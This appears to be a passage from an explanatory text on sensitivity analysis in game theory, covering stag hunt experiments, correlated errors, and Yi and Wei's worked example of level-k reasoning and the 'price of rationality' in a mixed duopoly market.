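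The same game can produce different behaviour in different settings. One of Dal Bó and colleagues' games tolerates a failure rate of 38 percent. When people played it alongside 15 others, only 20 percent hunted stag in the last round, but the rate was significantly higher among people who played it on its own. Behaviour also depends on the players' history. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of similar stag hunts converged on stag when a convention emerged. An estimate from strangers in a laboratory may therefore be too pessimistic for hunters who have worked together for years.

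### Errors that happen together

A failure rate also leaves out whether the hunters fail on the same days. Suppose each plans to hunt stag but hunts hare 25 percent of the time:

| When they fail | Both hunt stag | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same days | 75% | 7.5 |
| Independently | 56% | 6.0 |
| Never on the same day | 50% | 5.5 |

These two hunters do better when their errors coincide, because neither is left waiting for a stag alone. If the data don't show how often the errors coincide, the report should give the whole range, here 5.5 to 7.5.

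### A published example from mixed markets

In *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, Yi and Wei (2024) carry out a sensitivity analysis for a market with a profit-maximising private firm and a welfare-maximising public supplier. Both choose how much to produce, and the public supplier has limited capacity. The paper's main example is electricity generation. Yi and Wei vary each supplier's level of reasoning and calculate the "price of rationality", which is welfare in Nash equilibrium divided by welfare under level-k play. A value above 1 means that welfare is lower under level-k play than in equilibrium.

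For example, suppose the price is 20 minus total output, each unit costs 8 to produce, and the public supplier can make at most 10 units. Welfare is highest, at 72, when total output is 12. In Nash equilibrium, the public supplier produces 10 and the private firm 1, for a welfare of 71.5. Yi and Wei assume that level-0 suppliers produce half of what they reasonably could, which here is 6 for the private firm and 5 for the public supplier. A level-1 private firm best-responds to 5 by producing 3.5. The outcome then depends on the public supplier's level:

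| Public supplier's level | Its output | Total output | Welfare | Price of rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.5 | 65.9 | 1.085 |
| 1 | 6 | 9.5 | 68.9 | 1.038 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 12 | 72.0 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 9 | 12.5 | 71.9 | 0.995 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 1.009 |

Yi and Wei proved that welfare is always highest when the public supplier reasons exactly one level deeper than the private firm, since it then predicts the firm's output correctly. A public supplier that reasons further than that expects the firm to produce less than it does, and so produces too much. If the public supplier reasons less deeply than the firm, welfare is never higher than in Nash equilibrium. If it reasons at least as deeply, welfare can be higher, lower or the same, depending on capacity.

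Yi and Wei also ask what the public supplier should do if it doesn't know the firm's level. The firm might produce anything from 1 to 6 units. Producing 8.5, the level-2 amount, guarantees a welfare of at least 68.9, while producing at full capacity guarantees only 64. They prove that the level-2 amount always gives the highest guaranteed welfare. Knowing how common each level is may add little, since if levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, the output that maximises expected welfare in this example is about 8.4.

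A public supplier can sometimes achieve higher welfare by maximising something other than welfare. If both suppliers are at level 1 and the public one maximises welfare, it expects the firm to produce 6, produces 6 itself, and welfare is 68.9. If it instead maximises welfare minus 5/12 of the firm's profit, it produces 8.5 and welfare reaches 72, because the penalty on the firm's profit exactly offsets the effect of its mistaken forecast. Yi and Wei proved that when both suppliers reason at the same level, the right weight on the firm's profit makes welfare at least as high as in Nash equilibrium, although choosing that weight requires knowing the level.

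Yi and Wei vary the depth of reasoning and the public supplier's capacity, but not what level-0 suppliers do. Their results depend on level-0 behaviour as much as the stag hunt's do. If level-0 suppliers produced the equilibrium amounts of 1 and 10, every higher level would do the same, and the price of rationality would always be 1. The study cites evidence that level-k models fit real behaviour, including in the Texas electricity market, but it does not measure the levels of actual suppliers in a mixed market. It therefore covers the first five steps of a sensitivity analysis for one model of error, but not the comparison with measured behaviour.
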